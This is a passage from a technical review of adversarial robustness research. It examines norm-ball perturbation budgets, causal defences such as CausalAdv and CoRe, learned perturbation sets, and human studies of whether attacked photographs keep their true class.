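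The attacker can change only δ, not content or style, so the norm bound must be small enough that δ does not alter what people see. Zhang, Gong and colleagues use an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 for MNIST, but Tramèr and colleagues found that an attacker can turn some digits into others at that budget.

Those digits also contradict the claim that networks would change their answers when people do, because the network adversarially trained at 0.3 did not give the new class for any of the automatically changed digits. Adversarial training aims for the same answer throughout the ball, including on digits that no attack found, and an attack that follows the slope of the loss may rarely find digits like these.

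The ban on changing S is also hard to reconcile with the introduction, which attributes the difference between natural and adversarial examples to style, which the paper also calls nuisance factors.

### From the graph to adversarial training

Since they blame the change in the association between style and label, the researchers train the network to keep that association the same under attack. Their objective is

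min over θ of d(P(Y | X), P_θ(Y | X̃)) + λ · average over s of d(P(Y | X, s), P_θ(Y | X̃, s))

Here d measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and λ sets the weight of the part about style. Nobody can compute these distributions directly, so the researchers replace them with losses on natural and attacked pictures. The network then minimises the average of

loss(h(X + δ_adv), Y) + γ · loss(h(X), Y) + λ · [ loss(g(s(X + δ_adv)), Y) + β · loss(g(s(X)), Y) ]

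The first term is ordinary adversarial training, and the second is ordinary training on the natural picture. The new part is in the square brackets, where a second classifier g predicts the label from s(X), an estimate of the picture's style. Because g and h share most of the network, training g also changes h.

The researchers point out that setting γ and λ to zero leaves exactly the objective of Mądry and colleagues. A second version replaces Y in the first term with the network's prediction for the natural picture. With λ at zero, this version becomes TRADES, another widely used form of adversarial training. The causal analysis therefore adds a term to existing methods and keeps their norm ball and their assumption that the original label is correct throughout the ball.

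The method depends heavily on its estimate of style, because the training pictures have no style labels. The network turns each picture into an internal list of numbers, and a linear map W_c turns that list into logits. The researchers use the logits as the estimate of content. To estimate style, they use a second map W_s that picks out the directions with no effect on the logits, and add Gaussian noise to represent the variety of possible styles. If the internal numbers follow a Gaussian distribution, a suitable choice of W_s makes the two estimates statistically independent.

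In this method, "style" means whatever the logits leave out, which may include content, as it did in the invertible network of Jacobsen and colleagues. They fixed this by removing class information from that part, whereas *CausalAdv* trains g to predict the class from it. The extra term might help only because it gives the shared network a second task on attacked pictures, whether or not g uses anything like lighting or texture.

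### What the extra term gains

The researchers added their term to the method of Mądry and colleagues (CausalAdv-M) and to TRADES (CausalAdv-T). The table shows per cent accuracy for a ResNet-18 at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, measured at the best point in training. PGD and C&W are 20-step attacks that use different losses.

| Method | CIFAR-10, unaltered | CIFAR-10, PGD | CIFAR-10, C&W | CIFAR-100, unaltered | CIFAR-100, PGD | CIFAR-100, C&W |
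|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 83.6 | 51.9 | 51.0 | 56.0 | 25.2 | 24.0 |
| CausalAdv-M | 80.4 | 54.4 | 52.5 | 54.1 | 27.6 | 25.4 |
| TRADES | 81.4 | 53.6 | 51.4 | 53.9 | 27.9 | 24.1 |
| CausalAdv-T | 81.2 | 54.6 | 53.0 | 53.2 | 28.6 | 25.7 |

The term raised robust accuracy in every comparison, by between 0.7 and 2.5 points, but CausalAdv-M lowered accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures by about three points. Under AutoAttack, the sequence of attacks that RobustBench uses, a larger network's robust accuracy rose from 49.58 to 51.56 per cent with CausalAdv-M and from 52.46 to 54.09 per cent with CausalAdv-T. On MNIST, where all the methods were already above 95 per cent at their best points, the gains were below one point.

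CausalAdv-M's advantage was larger at the end of training. Networks often lose robustness on test images if adversarial training goes on too long. Under PGD on CIFAR-10, the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' method fell from 51.9 to 46.4 per cent, while CausalAdv-M's fell only from 54.4 to 51.8 per cent.

The gain also depends on the form of g. The researchers use a linear g to derive their formula for averaging over styles, but the CIFAR-10 results in the table match those they report for a non-linear g. With a linear g, the gain of CausalAdv-M under the C&W attack falls from 1.5 points to 0.4.

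Another experiment tests the proposed mechanism more directly. The researchers sorted CIFAR-10 pictures by how much an attack changed the prediction that uses the estimated style. CausalAdv-M was more robust than the method of Mądry and colleagues on the pictures with large changes. This fits the explanation, but the experiment relies on the same estimate of style as the training.

All the reported attacks stayed inside an ℓ∞ ball. A network that relies less on style should also perform better under new lighting or textures, but these experiments don't test that. Higher robust accuracy at 8/255 is consistent with the causal explanation, but also with the extra term merely being a good regulariser for adversarial training.

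### The perturbation sets of other causal defences

*Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (Zhao, Ma and colleagues, 2022) uses a causal graph in which style influences both a text and its label. For example, professional film critics may use more jargon and also give harsher reviews. A model that has learned to associate jargon with bad reviews can then misread a favourable review if an attacker adds jargon. The attacker may replace any number of words, each with one from a fixed list of similar words. The researchers assume that a human reader would give every resulting text the same label as the original.

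This set doesn't involve a norm, but the method brings one back. An encoder turns the text into a list of numbers, and the classifier averages its predictions over many random additions of Gaussian noise, which stands for style. If p₁ is the average score of the leading class and p₂ that of the runner-up, the answer provably stays the same within an ℓ2 distance of

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

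where σ is the spread of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 1 and scores of 0.9 and 0.1, R is about 1.28. The certificate holds if the encoder places every permitted rewording within that distance of the original. The method, CISS, certified 90.6 per cent of test reviews on YELP and 76.5 per cent on IMDB, about seven points more than the next best method on each. Whether the certified answer is still right depends on the word lists.

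*Demystifying Causal Features on Adversarial Examples and Causal Inoculation for Robust Network* (Kim, Lee and Ro, 2023) uses instrumental variables, a method from economics. To estimate how education affects earnings, economists have used distance to the nearest college as an instrument, because it influences education but affects earnings only through education. The paper's instrument is the change that an attack causes in a network's internal features. In both training and testing, the attack is limited to an ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255, or 4/255 for Tiny-ImageNet. The paper's method, CAFE, improved the robust accuracy of five kinds of adversarial training under AutoAttack on three datasets. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, it raised robust accuracy from 43.0 to 46.2 per cent for standard adversarial training and from 47.4 to 48.5 per cent for the strongest of the five.

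To show that the instrument has no direct effect on the outcome, Kim and colleagues fed the feature change alone into the rest of the network, which then predicted the correct label 0.0 per cent of the time. But CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so a signal unrelated to the label should produce about 10 per cent correct answers. A score of zero means the feature change reliably moves the prediction away from the correct class. This is expected because the attacker uses the correct class to compute the perturbation, but it makes the test weak evidence that the instrument is valid.

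*CausalDiff* (2024) doesn't rely on particular attacks during training. It uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to separate the factors that cause an image's label from the other factors behind the image. Its developers report 86.39 per cent robustness on CIFAR-10 against attacks unseen in training, but this figure comes from their own tests, not from RobustBench. In their evaluation on artificial data, they still used norms, running a 100-step PGD attack at a range of budgets and measuring in ℓ2 and ℓ∞ how large a perturbation has to be to change the model's answer. A later paper, *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026), combines causal ideas with adversarial training and cites both AutoAttack and RobustBench.

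## The case for defining attacks as style changes of any size

*CausalAdv* forbids changes of style. In 2017, Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen took a more direct approach that allows them, however much the pixels change. They wanted a classifier that keeps working when lighting, image quality or posture changes, even if the change is much larger than any in the training data.

### Two ways to limit a shift

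Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen consider shifts in the whole distribution of pictures, meaning how often each combination of label, object and style occurs. A robust classifier f has the lowest average loss under the worst distribution F in some permitted class:

min over f of [ max over F in the class of the average loss under F ]

The usual class contains every distribution close to the training distribution F₀:

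{ F : D(F, F₀) ≤ ε }

D is a general distance such as the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average change to the pictures that turns one distribution into the other. If that change is measured by distance in pixels, this class has the same weakness as the norm ball. If it includes making every bold E brighter, it also includes turning every bold E into an F that is still labeled "E".

Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen replace it with a class that limits only how far style moves:

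{ F : D_style(F, F₀) ≤ ξ }

In their causal graph, the label and the identity of the object determine the core features, which are the content. Outside influences can add a shift Δ to the style features but can't change the core features, so the class never contains an F labelled "E", however large ξ is.

A shift in a single style feature is measured as its square divided by the feature's variance among pictures of the same object. For example, if the brightness of such pictures has a standard deviation of 0.1, brightening all of them by 0.2 gives (0.2/0.1)² = 4. The limit ξ applies to the average of this measure over the pictures, so ξ = 4 also permits brightening a quarter of them by 0.4 and leaving the rest unchanged. A norm ball, by contrast, limits the change to each picture.

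Dividing by the variance has a drawback when a style feature never varies among the training pictures of an object. The feature's variance is then zero, so any shift in it counts as infinitely large, and the class offers no protection against that shift.

### Penalising different answers for the same object

The researchers don't assume that anyone knows the style features. They assume that some of the training pictures show the same object under different conditions, such as several photographs of one person, and that someone has recorded which pictures belong together. Their method, conditional variance regularisation (CoRe), adds a penalty to the ordinary training loss:

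average loss + λ · average over groups of [ variance of the predictions within the group ]

A group consists of pictures of the same object with the same label. If the network's logits for two photographs of one person wearing glasses are 3 and 1, their mean is 2 and their variance, which is penalized, is 1. The network can remove this penalty by giving both photographs the same logit. Differences between people add nothing to the penalty, and neither does a picture that is alone in its group.

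A classifier that gives every picture the same answer would also have no penalty, but it would have a high ordinary loss. Unlike the CoRe penalty, an ordinary penalty on the size of the network's weights reduces variation between objects as well as within groups. In one experiment, strengthening the CoRe penalty reduced the variation within groups relative to the variation between them, but strengthening the weight penalty did not.

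### Two theorems with different limits

The first theorem covers style shifts of unlimited size, but only for a simple model. The classifier is a logistic regression with two classes, which multiplies each pixel by a weight, adds up the results and turns this score into a probability. Style has to affect the picture linearly, through a matrix W:

x = k(core) + W · style

If θ is the list of weights, a style shift Δ changes the score by θ · WΔ. Unless this change is zero for every Δ, a large enough shift in the wrong direction can make the loss arbitrarily large. Two pictures of the same object have the same core features, so they differ only by W times the difference in style. A very strong penalty forces the classifier to give them the same score. With enough pairs whose styles differ in enough directions, θ · WΔ must be zero for every Δ.

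Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen prove that, with an infinitely strong penalty, the classifier's worst-case loss approaches the lowest possible value as the amount of data grows. A classifier trained in the ordinary way has infinite worst-case loss. The theorem assumes that there are at least as many grouped examples as style features, that each style feature has a separate effect on the picture, and that there is enough random variation in style.

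The bold E shows why this approach avoids the dilemma of the norm ball. Brightening adds the same amount to every pixel, so it doesn't affect a classifier's score if the weights sum to zero. Suppose a classifier adds up the 100 pixels of the bottom bar and subtracts 100 background pixels. The E scores 95 − 5 = 90 and the F scores 5 − 5 = 0, so a threshold of 45 separates them. Brightening changes neither score until some pixels reach white. Even at +0.2, where the letter's pixels stop at 1, the E scores 100 − 25 = 75. This brightening has size 19.5 and leaves the classification unchanged, while the change from E to F has size 9 and alters it, because the two changes point in different directions.

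The linear model has no upper limit on brightness, but overexposure destroys the content of a real photograph. So "any size" can only mean any size at which the content is still visible.

The second theorem applies to general loss functions, including those of deep networks if they are smooth enough, but only to small shifts. It uses the standard deviation of the loss within each group and states that, approximately,

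worst average loss over the class ≈ average loss on the training distribution + √ξ · average standard deviation within groups

Setting λ to √ξ therefore protects against shifts up to ξ, and a larger expected shift requires a larger penalty. The approximation assumes that the loss changes smoothly with style and that style varies little in the training data. The researchers warn that other terms may dominate for larger shifts, and that the formula applies to unlimited data rather than a finite sample. Neither theorem guarantees that a deep network will withstand large changes of style, so the case for such changes depends on experiments.

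### Reversing the link between style and label

Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen also ran their glasses experiment with image quality instead of brightness. They compressed the training photographs with glasses more heavily, which lowered the quality by an amount people could barely see. The ordinary network had an error rate of 2 per cent on new photographs with the same link between quality and glasses. When the researchers compressed the photographs without glasses instead, the error rate rose to 65 per cent, higher than the 50 per cent expected from random guessing.

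The table shows this experiment and three others with the same design. The numbers are error rates in per cent.

| Task | Style linked to the label | Ordinary, same link | Ordinary, link changed | CoRe, same link | CoRe, link changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glasses or none | Image quality | 2 | 65 | 13 | 28 |
| Man or woman | Glasses | 2 | 39 | 6 | 24 |
| Adult or child (stick figures) | Movement | 3 | 41 | 4 | 9 |
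| Horse or elephant | Colour | 24 | about 52 | 30 | 30 |

CoRe did much better when the link changed but worse when the link stayed the same, because it did not use a clue that was still useful in that case. The improvement for the stick figures required only 50 pairs among 20,000 training pictures.

The choice of groups had a large effect. In the glasses experiment, the groups were different photographs of the same person, which varied in much more than image quality. When the researchers paired each photograph with a copy of itself at another quality, CoRe's error after the reversal fell from 28 to 13 per cent. Adding the same copies to the training data without the penalty made almost no difference, because pictures with glasses still had lower quality. But someone had to know that quality was the problem before using the copies.

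Glasses are content in the first task and style in the second. The task has to determine which they are, because nothing in a photograph of a man with glasses does. In the second experiment, the groups marked glasses as style, since some people appeared both with and without them.

The researchers ask whether grey is part of being an elephant. In their experiment, they added grey copies of 250 elephant pictures and penalised the network for answering differently on a picture and its copy. The network then had the same error rate when the elephants were reddish brown and the horses grey. This shows that CoRe can make a network ignore colour, but the researchers had already decided that colour didn't matter. If a biologist wanted to separate two species that differ only in colour, pairing pictures with grey copies in this way would train the network to miss the difference.

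### Learning the changes from pairs of pictures

CoRe compares pictures that already exist, whereas adversarial training needs a set of pictures to search for the worst one. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, build such a set from pairs (x, x̃), where x̃ is a changed version of x, such as the same scene under another lamp. They train a generator g that turns x and a short list of numbers z into a changed picture, and define the set as

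S(x) = { g(z, x) : ‖z‖ ≤ ε }

A norm ball still applies, but it limits z, which describes the change, instead of the pixels. For example, if z were only the amount of added light, a radius of 0.2 would include the brightened E and exclude every F.

The generator is a conditional variational autoencoder. During training, one network receives both pictures of a pair and estimates which values of z would turn x into x̃. A second network receives only x and estimates which values of z are likely in general. The training rewards accurate reconstruction of x̃ and penalises differences between the two estimates.

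Wong and Kolter prove that if this training goes well enough, the set contains a close approximation of each real changed picture, so an attacker who searches the set won't miss the real changes. Under the same condition, randomly chosen values of z also produce pictures that are close to the real ones on average, which makes the set useful for ordinary data augmentation. The proof's bound on the error depends on how well the autoencoder has trained, and they note that real autoencoders may not reach the ideal limit. The guarantee covers the kinds of change in the pairs, and people can test how well it carries over to new pairs.

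Neither property prevents the set from also containing pictures with different content. Wong and Kolter acknowledge that their training doesn't control the largest deviation inside the set. They give the example of a function with a very narrow spike, where the function's average approaches zero as its peak grows without limit. Similarly, a generator could be accurate for almost every value of z but badly wrong at one, and an attack that looks for the highest loss might find that value.

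They choose the radius so that the perturbation set covers all the pairs in a validation set, and argue that a perturbation set that is too large is generally better than one that is too small, because a small set leaves out real attacks. The digit experiments of Tramèr and colleagues are a reason to disagree, since a set that is too large can also include changes of content. Defining the set in the space of causes removes this problem only if z controls nothing but style.

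### How well the learned sets work

Wong and Kolter trained one generator on CIFAR-10 pictures with 12 kinds of corruption, such as fog, blur and pixelation. The table shows accuracy in per cent for four ways of training a classifier. "Unseen" refers to three kinds of corruption that were missing from the training data. The last two columns show accuracy on the worst pictures that an attack found in the learned set.

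| Training pictures | Unaltered | Corrupted | Unseen | Worst case, ε = 3.9 | Worst case, ε = 10.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2 | 67.0 | 68.1 | 17.8 | 10.1 |
| Real corrupted pictures | 90.6 | 87.7 | 85.0 | 37.2 | 17.8 |
| Random pictures from the learned set | 94.5 | 90.5 | 89.6 | 63.3 | 43.4 |
| Worst pictures from the learned set | 94.6 | 90.3 | 89.9 | 66.1 | 55.6 |

The worst-case columns are biased towards the last two methods, because the attack uses the same generator as their training. The scores in those columns also treat the original label as correct, however the generator has changed the picture. The unseen corruptions are better evidence, since they don't come from the generator. Both methods that used the learned set did better on these corruptions than training on real corrupted pictures did. Training on the worst pictures was hardly better than training on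 random ones, so the benefit came from using the learned set rather than from searching it for the worst pictures.

A second generator learned changes of lighting from photographs of about a thousand scenes, each under 25 different lights. The task was to label the material of each part of a scene. Under the strongest attack, training on the worst generated lighting gave an accuracy of 35.4 per cent, compared with 27.1 for training on the real photographs. This greater robustness to generated lighting did not bring greater accuracy on real photographs under varied lighting, where training on the worst generated lighting gave 41.7 per cent and training on the real photographs gave 45.2.

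### Learning the changes without pairs

Pairs are hard to collect for some changes. Nobody can easily photograph the same street at the same moment in sunshine and in a snowstorm. Robey, Hassani and Pappas (2020), in *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning*, need only two separate collections, such as traffic signs in sunshine and other traffic signs in snow. They call their generator G a model of natural variation, and train a classifier with parameters θ by solving

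min over θ of the average of [ max over δ in Δ of loss(f_θ(G(x, δ)), y) ]

Here δ describes the change, such as how much snow to add. Setting G(x, δ) = x + δ and limiting the norm of δ gives ordinary adversarial training, so the norm ball is a special case. For some changes, such as rotation, people can write G directly. For others, a network learns to turn pictures from one collection into pictures that look as if they came from another.

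In his thesis, Robey assumes that the generators preserve the label, but the training objective doesn't guarantee it. The objective requires only that the generated pictures, taken together, have the same distribution as the second collection. Suppose both collections contain equal numbers of stop signs and yield signs. A generator that turned every sunny stop sign into a snowy yield sign, and every sunny yield sign into a snowy stop sign, would match the second collection perfectly. The network Robey uses has separate parts for what a picture shows and for its conditions, which makes such a swap less likely. Training on pairs would rule it out, because each snowy picture would show the same sign as its partner.

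One of his experiments shows how much depends on the design of the network. In the training data, every 0 had a red background and every other digit a blue one. The test digits all had red backgrounds. An ordinary classifier got 9.8 per cent of them right, about what one would expect if it called every red digit a 0. With the learned generator, accuracy rose to 97.5 per cent, because the generator could produce other digits on red. But the training data were equally consistent with red being part of what makes a digit a 0. The generator treated colour as style because of how it was built, and this happened to suit the task.

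### Searching the generated pictures

Finding the worst δ exactly is too hard, so Robey compares three approximations. The first tries several random values of δ and keeps the one with the highest loss. The second follows the slope of the loss, as norm-bounded attacks do. The third trains on all the random values without looking for the worst. The table shows percentage accuracy on real photographs of house numbers (SVHN) and traffic signs after a change of conditions.

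| Change from training to test | Ordinary training | Worst of 10 random values | Following the slope | All of 5 random values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers, low to high contrast | 35.2 | 58.1 | 40.7 | 62.1 |
| House numbers, bright to dark | 33.3 | 66.5 | 19.3 | 63.2 |
| Traffic signs, low to high contrast | 67.0 | 73.9 | 78.8 | 78.4 |
| Traffic signs, dark to bright | 65.0 | 79.1 | 74.8 | 82.0 |

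Most of the gains are large, but the comparison isn't entirely fair because the generator had learned from training pictures taken under the new conditions, while the ordinary classifier had seen none. The gains were small where the new conditions had little effect on accuracy. For house numbers without colour, accuracy rose only from 74.5 to 75.0 per cent at best.

Following the slope was unreliable, and on dark house numbers it was worse than ordinary training. Robey suggests that it searches too close to each picture and misses the more varied examples that random values give. In three of the four rows, training on all the random values did better than keeping only the worst one, which agrees with Wong and Kolter's result on unseen corruptions. But these tests measure average accuracy under new conditions, and an attacker who can choose the lighting for each picture might still find failures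 that don't show up in the averages.

The generators can also be reused on other datasets. Robey trained one to change the brightness of German traffic signs, then used it to train a classifier for a different set of signs, CURE-TSR. Accuracy on dark pictures rose from 47.6 per cent to as much as 73.0. A generator that had learned to recolour the backgrounds of digits also worked on handwritten letters and pictures of clothing, although the results lost some detail and contained artefacts. Losing detail may matter more for letters than for clothing, because it could turn a Q into an O.

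### Shifts in a table of measurements

The same idea applies to tabular data, where each column is a measured variable and a structural causal model describes how the columns affect each other. Suppose a bank records each applicant's monthly income I and savings S, in thousands, and that savings follow the equation S = 3I + u, where u stands for everything else that affects them. An attacker who shifts income by δ₁ and savings by a further δ₂ produces the row

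I′ = I + δ₁

S′ = S + 3δ₁ + δ₂

A limit such as δ₁² + δ₂² ≤ 1 then applies to the interventions, and the equations determine their effects. Raising income by 1 also raises savings by 3, so the row moves by √10 ≈ 3.2. An ℓ2 ball needs at least this radius to include the new row. But a ball of that size also includes a row in which income falls by 3 and savings stay the same, and producing that row would take interventions about nine times as large as the limit allows.

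This method needs the right equations, though it doesn't need a generator or pictures of the same object. If the true factor is 1 instead of 3, the set contains the wrong rows. Even with the right equations, each row is only guaranteed to be a possible result of the permitted interventions, and the right answer can change. A higher income may make an applicant more likely to repay a loan, and then the bank's model should respond. To preserve the true class, the attacker may shift only variables that have no influence on it, directly or through other columns, so someone has to know which variables these are.

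### Whether the list of styles can be complete

Each of these methods protects only against the changes that somebody has supplied, whether as groups, pairs, collections or equations. For example, the classifier that ignores brightening can still fail when the contrast is reduced. It gives the bold E a score of 90, but it gives the faint E, drawn at 0.5 on a background of 0.4, a score of only 50 − 40 = 10. That is below the threshold of 45, so the classifier calls it an F. Contrast is also part of style, but reducing it isn't the same as adding light, and pairs of pictures that differ only in brightness contain no examples of it.

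There is some evidence that protection extends beyond the supplied changes. Wong and Kolter's classifiers did well on three unseen corruptions, although these came from the same broad families as the supplied ones (blur, weather and digital faults). Robey reports that classifiers trained with light snow were up to 15 percentage points more accurate in heavier snow than the alternatives. He also chained a generator for contrast to one for brightness, which raised accuracy by nearly 25 points when both changed at once. People can add new kinds of change one at a time, but they have to think of each one or collect pictures of it.

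A complete list of style changes would be as hard to produce as a perfect classifier. If all 7s have the same content, any two of them differ only in style, so the set of all pictures that can be made by changing the style of one 7 contains every other 7. A program that could tell whether a picture belongs to this set could recognise every 7. Tramèr and colleagues proved the same difficulty for distances that agree perfectly with the oracle.

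A partial list is much easier to produce. A photographer who switches on another lamp without moving the camera or the scene knows that the objects haven't changed, without having to name them. The pairs in the lighting dataset record this, and a classifier can use them without anyone solving the classification task first. Unlike with a norm ball, people can check the assumption by looking at how the pictures were made. If a generator produces new pictures, people have to check those too.

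A model that is protected against known changes of style also isn't necessarily protected against computed pixel patterns. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen point out that their penalty works in the same way as adversarial logit pairing, which other researchers had proposed as a defence against such patterns. That defence had given mixed results in tests against ℓ∞ perturbations, and Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen leave open whether this kind of penalty is an effective defence.

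## Do perturbations at standard budgets change what people see?

The perturbations that changed which digit people saw in MNIST images had much larger ℓ∞ budgets than the 8/255 that is usual for colour photographs. Those experiments are therefore compatible with the claim that perturbations within 8/255 leave a photograph's true class unchanged. Several research teams have tested how people respond to altered photographs.

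A perturbation can affect people's answers in several ways. It might bias their judgement, so that a dog looks very slightly more like a cat but everyone still calls it a dog and the true class stays the same. It might spoil the picture so badly that nobody can name the animal, in which case the old label is wrong but no new class replaces it. Or it might make people see a cat. Only a picture that has changed in this last way can be an invariance-based adversarial example.

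### The photographs that defeated a strong model

Bartoldson and colleagues tested the assumption on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Under AutoAttack, their best model classified 73.71 per cent of the 10,000 test pictures correctly and got the other 2,629 wrong. Three people, working at their own pace, classified the attacked versions of these 2,629 pictures and then the clean versions. They chose among the ten classes and marked their confidence as low or high. GPT-4, a language model that can also interpret pictures, classified the attacked versions too.

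Human accuracy was on average 25 per cent lower on the attacked pictures than on clean ones, and each person's accuracy fell by at least 21 per cent. The researchers called an attacked picture valid if at least two of the four labellers gave the original label, or one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 pictures were invalid, which is 28 per cent of the attacked pictures that the model misclassified and 7 per cent of the whole test set.

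For 39 per cent of the invalid pictures (about 284, or nearly 3 in every 100 test pictures), most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the model. Bartoldson and colleagues call these pictures deceptive, because the attack had added features of birds, deer or dogs that the clean pictures did not contain. They call the other invalid pictures ambiguous, because these no longer show any clear object.

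The deceptive pictures are evidence that some balls of radius 8/255 contain another class, even though Yang and colleagues found that the classes in the dataset itself are much further apart.

The model's answer to these pictures changed along with people's, so they are not invariance-based adversarial examples. Robust accuracy counts the model's new answer as an error even though it matches people's. The study included only pictures that the model got wrong, so it could not find any on which people's answers change and the model's does not. An attack that aims at another class without using the model, like Tramèr and colleagues' attack on digits, might find more changes of class at the same budget.

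To estimate human accuracy on the whole test set, the researchers assumed that people would be right about all 7,371 pictures that the model got right. This gives an average of 90.46 per cent for the three people and 85.31 per cent for GPT-4. The assumption is generous, since people make mistakes even on easy pictures. The attacks were aimed at the model, and the researchers warn that the estimate doesn't predict how people would do against an attack aimed at them.

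But the attack didn't cause all of the remaining error. An average of 90.46 per cent implies that people read roughly 64 per cent of the 2,629 attacked pictures correctly. If that is 25 per cent below their accuracy on the clean versions, they also misread more than a tenth of the clean versions. The attack then accounts for only about six of the nearly ten percentage points of human error. The rule for validity depends only on answers to the attacked version, so some of the 727 pictures may have been hard to read before the attack.

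The three labellers were on the research team, so they knew the purpose of the study. A majority could be just two of the three, which is slightly below the 70 per cent agreement that Tramèr and colleagues required for digits. The team has put some of the pictures into an online quiz so that other people can add their answers. For now, the study is good evidence that some photographs lose their label at 8/255, but it gives only a rough estimate of how many do.

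Most of the failures are still errors by the model, because people could read 1,902 of the 2,629 pictures well enough to meet the rule. Removing the invalid pictures from the test raised the model's robust accuracy only to 79.49 per cent, while the estimate for people rose to 96.46 per cent. This supports the view of the norm ball as a minimum requirement for most photographs. But a perfect score on the full test is the wrong goal, because a model could reach it only by calling some pictures "horse" that people now see as a dog.

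The invalid pictures also make small gains in robust accuracy harder to interpret. *CausalAdv* raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by at most 2.5 points, less than the share of test pictures that became invalid here. But its networks were much weaker than this model, and attacks on weaker networks probably make fewer pictures invalid.

### Why attacks on stronger models spoil more pictures

An attack can succeed against an ordinary network by adding faint patterns that mean nothing to people. Adversarial training makes the network less sensitive to such patterns, so an attack with the same budget has to alter features the network still uses in order to succeed. If people use those features too, the attack may weaken the outline of a horse or add a texture that resembles a dog's coat. Bartoldson and colleagues report changes of this kind to edges, textures and colours in the attacked pictures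 that their model misclassified.

Invalid pictures also make up a larger share of the failures as models improve. Suppose an attacker could make 7 of every 100 test pictures invalid for any model. A model with 50 per cent robust accuracy fails on 50 pictures, so at most 7 of its 50 failures, or 14 per cent, would be on invalid pictures. A model with 90 per cent robust accuracy fails on 10, so the share could be as high as 70 per cent. Having people check the pictures therefore matters more as scores rise, and the record robust accuracy has risen to 75.28 per cent since the study.

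Bartoldson and colleagues propose removing invalid pictures from the benchmark. But they found the 727 pictures by attacking one model, and an attack on a different model may make different ones invalid. A fixed list could therefore go out of date, and people would have to look at thousands of pictures to check each new model's failures.

The weaker attacks used in training can cause the same problem. In one example, a ten-step attack changed a picture of a horse so that it could be either a horse or a dog, and adversarial training would have labelled it "horse". The researchers suggest removing such pictures from training as well, but they treat the result as preliminary and don't estimate how common these pictures are.

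### Small ℓ2 changes to larger photographs

*Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) compared attacks on ResNet-50 networks with different amounts of adversarial training. The researchers used ImageNet photographs of 224 by 224 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, or 150,528 numbers per photograph. Because most people don't know ImageNet's thousand detailed classes, they grouped some of them into nine broad ones, such as dog, bird and crab.

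They focused on perturbations with an ℓ2 size of up to 30, a range in which random noise does not stop people from recognising the object. For comparison, two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart. The researchers recruited 119 people online, showed them each picture for a fifth of a second, and asked them to choose one of nine buttons.

Perturbations computed from the ordinary network had almost no effect on people. With perturbations of size 30 from a network trained to withstand ℓ2 changes of up to 3, about 90 per cent of people's answers no longer named the original animal. When the attack targeted a particular other animal, people chose that animal 60 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent expected from guessing. Mixing in a real photograph of the target animal, scaled down to the same budget, had no such effect.

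The result supports the explanation that attacks on robust networks alter features that people use, though the effect on people didn't always grow with the training radius. A network trained at a radius of 1 produced much weaker effects than the network trained at 3, but training at 10 brought no further improvement. People also needed perturbations about twice as large as those that caused the same disruption in a second network with the same kind of training.

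A size of 30 is ten times the radius of 3 common in adversarial training on ImageNet. In the targeted attacks, the chance that people chose the intended animal passed 10 per cent at a size of about 9, three times the usual radius. So the study refutes the idea that people's judgments are stable at any size where random noise is harmless, but it doesn't show that photographs change class at the usual radius.

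The same caution applies to the goldfinch that Tramèr and colleagues replaced with a pineapple, a change with an ℓ2 size of 19. The whole change is where the bird was. Random noise of the same size would change each colour value by about 12/255 on average, in no meaningful pattern, if the picture had as many pixels as those used by Gaziv and colleagues.

But 19 is more than six times the usual radius of 3. At the same contrast, a replacement of size 3 could cover only about a fortieth of the area. Some photographs may contain objects that small, so even the usual ℓ2 ball could include a change of class for them. An ℓ∞ ball of 4/255 is better at excluding replacements, because no pixel can change by much. The largest change it allows to a picture of this size has an ℓ2 length of about 6.1, a third of the pineapple's.

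### Perturbations designed to mislead people

Most attacks try to fool a model, so they may miss changes inside the ball that would mislead a person. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, looked for changes that would mislead both. They attacked the CIFAR-10 model by Mądry and colleagues with two kinds of perturbation of the same size. One kept the picture as similar to the original as possible according to SSIM, a score meant to match how people judge picture quality. The other made the SSIM score low. Separate groups of people then classified the unaltered pictures and each kind of altered picture.

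| Pictures shown | Human accuracy, ℓ∞ test (size 0.1) | Human accuracy, ℓ2 test (size 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 91% | 93% |
| Altered, high similarity | 79% | 89% |
| Altered, low similarity | 36% | 57% |

The size of a perturbation is therefore a poor predictor of its effect on people unless one also knows its direction. A researcher who tested only the high-similarity pictures at an ℓ2 size of 6 would have found no significant loss of accuracy and might have called the budget safe.

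These budgets are still larger than the usual ones. An ℓ∞ size of 0.1 is about 25/255, roughly three times 8/255, and an ℓ2 size of 6 is twelve times the 0.5 that RobustBench uses. Sharif and colleagues accept that lower limits might make it impossible to mislead people, but add that such limits might also stop attacks from fooling models.

Lower accuracy also doesn't mean that people saw another object. The study reports how often people gave the original label, but not how often they agreed on a new one. On the low-similarity ℓ∞ pictures, people's average confidence fell from 4.45 to 3.04 on a five-point scale, which suggests that many pictures had become unclear. When the researchers edited MNIST digits by hand, people gave the original label only 3 per cent of the time, but their average confidence was 4.19, so they apparently saw a definite new digit.

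Tramèr and colleagues cite clearer changes of class from other research. At 16/255, a perturbation can make a photograph of a cat look like a print on a shower curtain, and "shower curtain" is also an ImageNet class. At 32/255, perturbations computed from a model with very little robustness can gradually turn CIFAR-10 pictures of one class into another. Tramèr and colleagues suspect that defences that aim for robustness to 32/255 changes on CIFAR-10 are already too invariant.

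### A slight bias or a changed class

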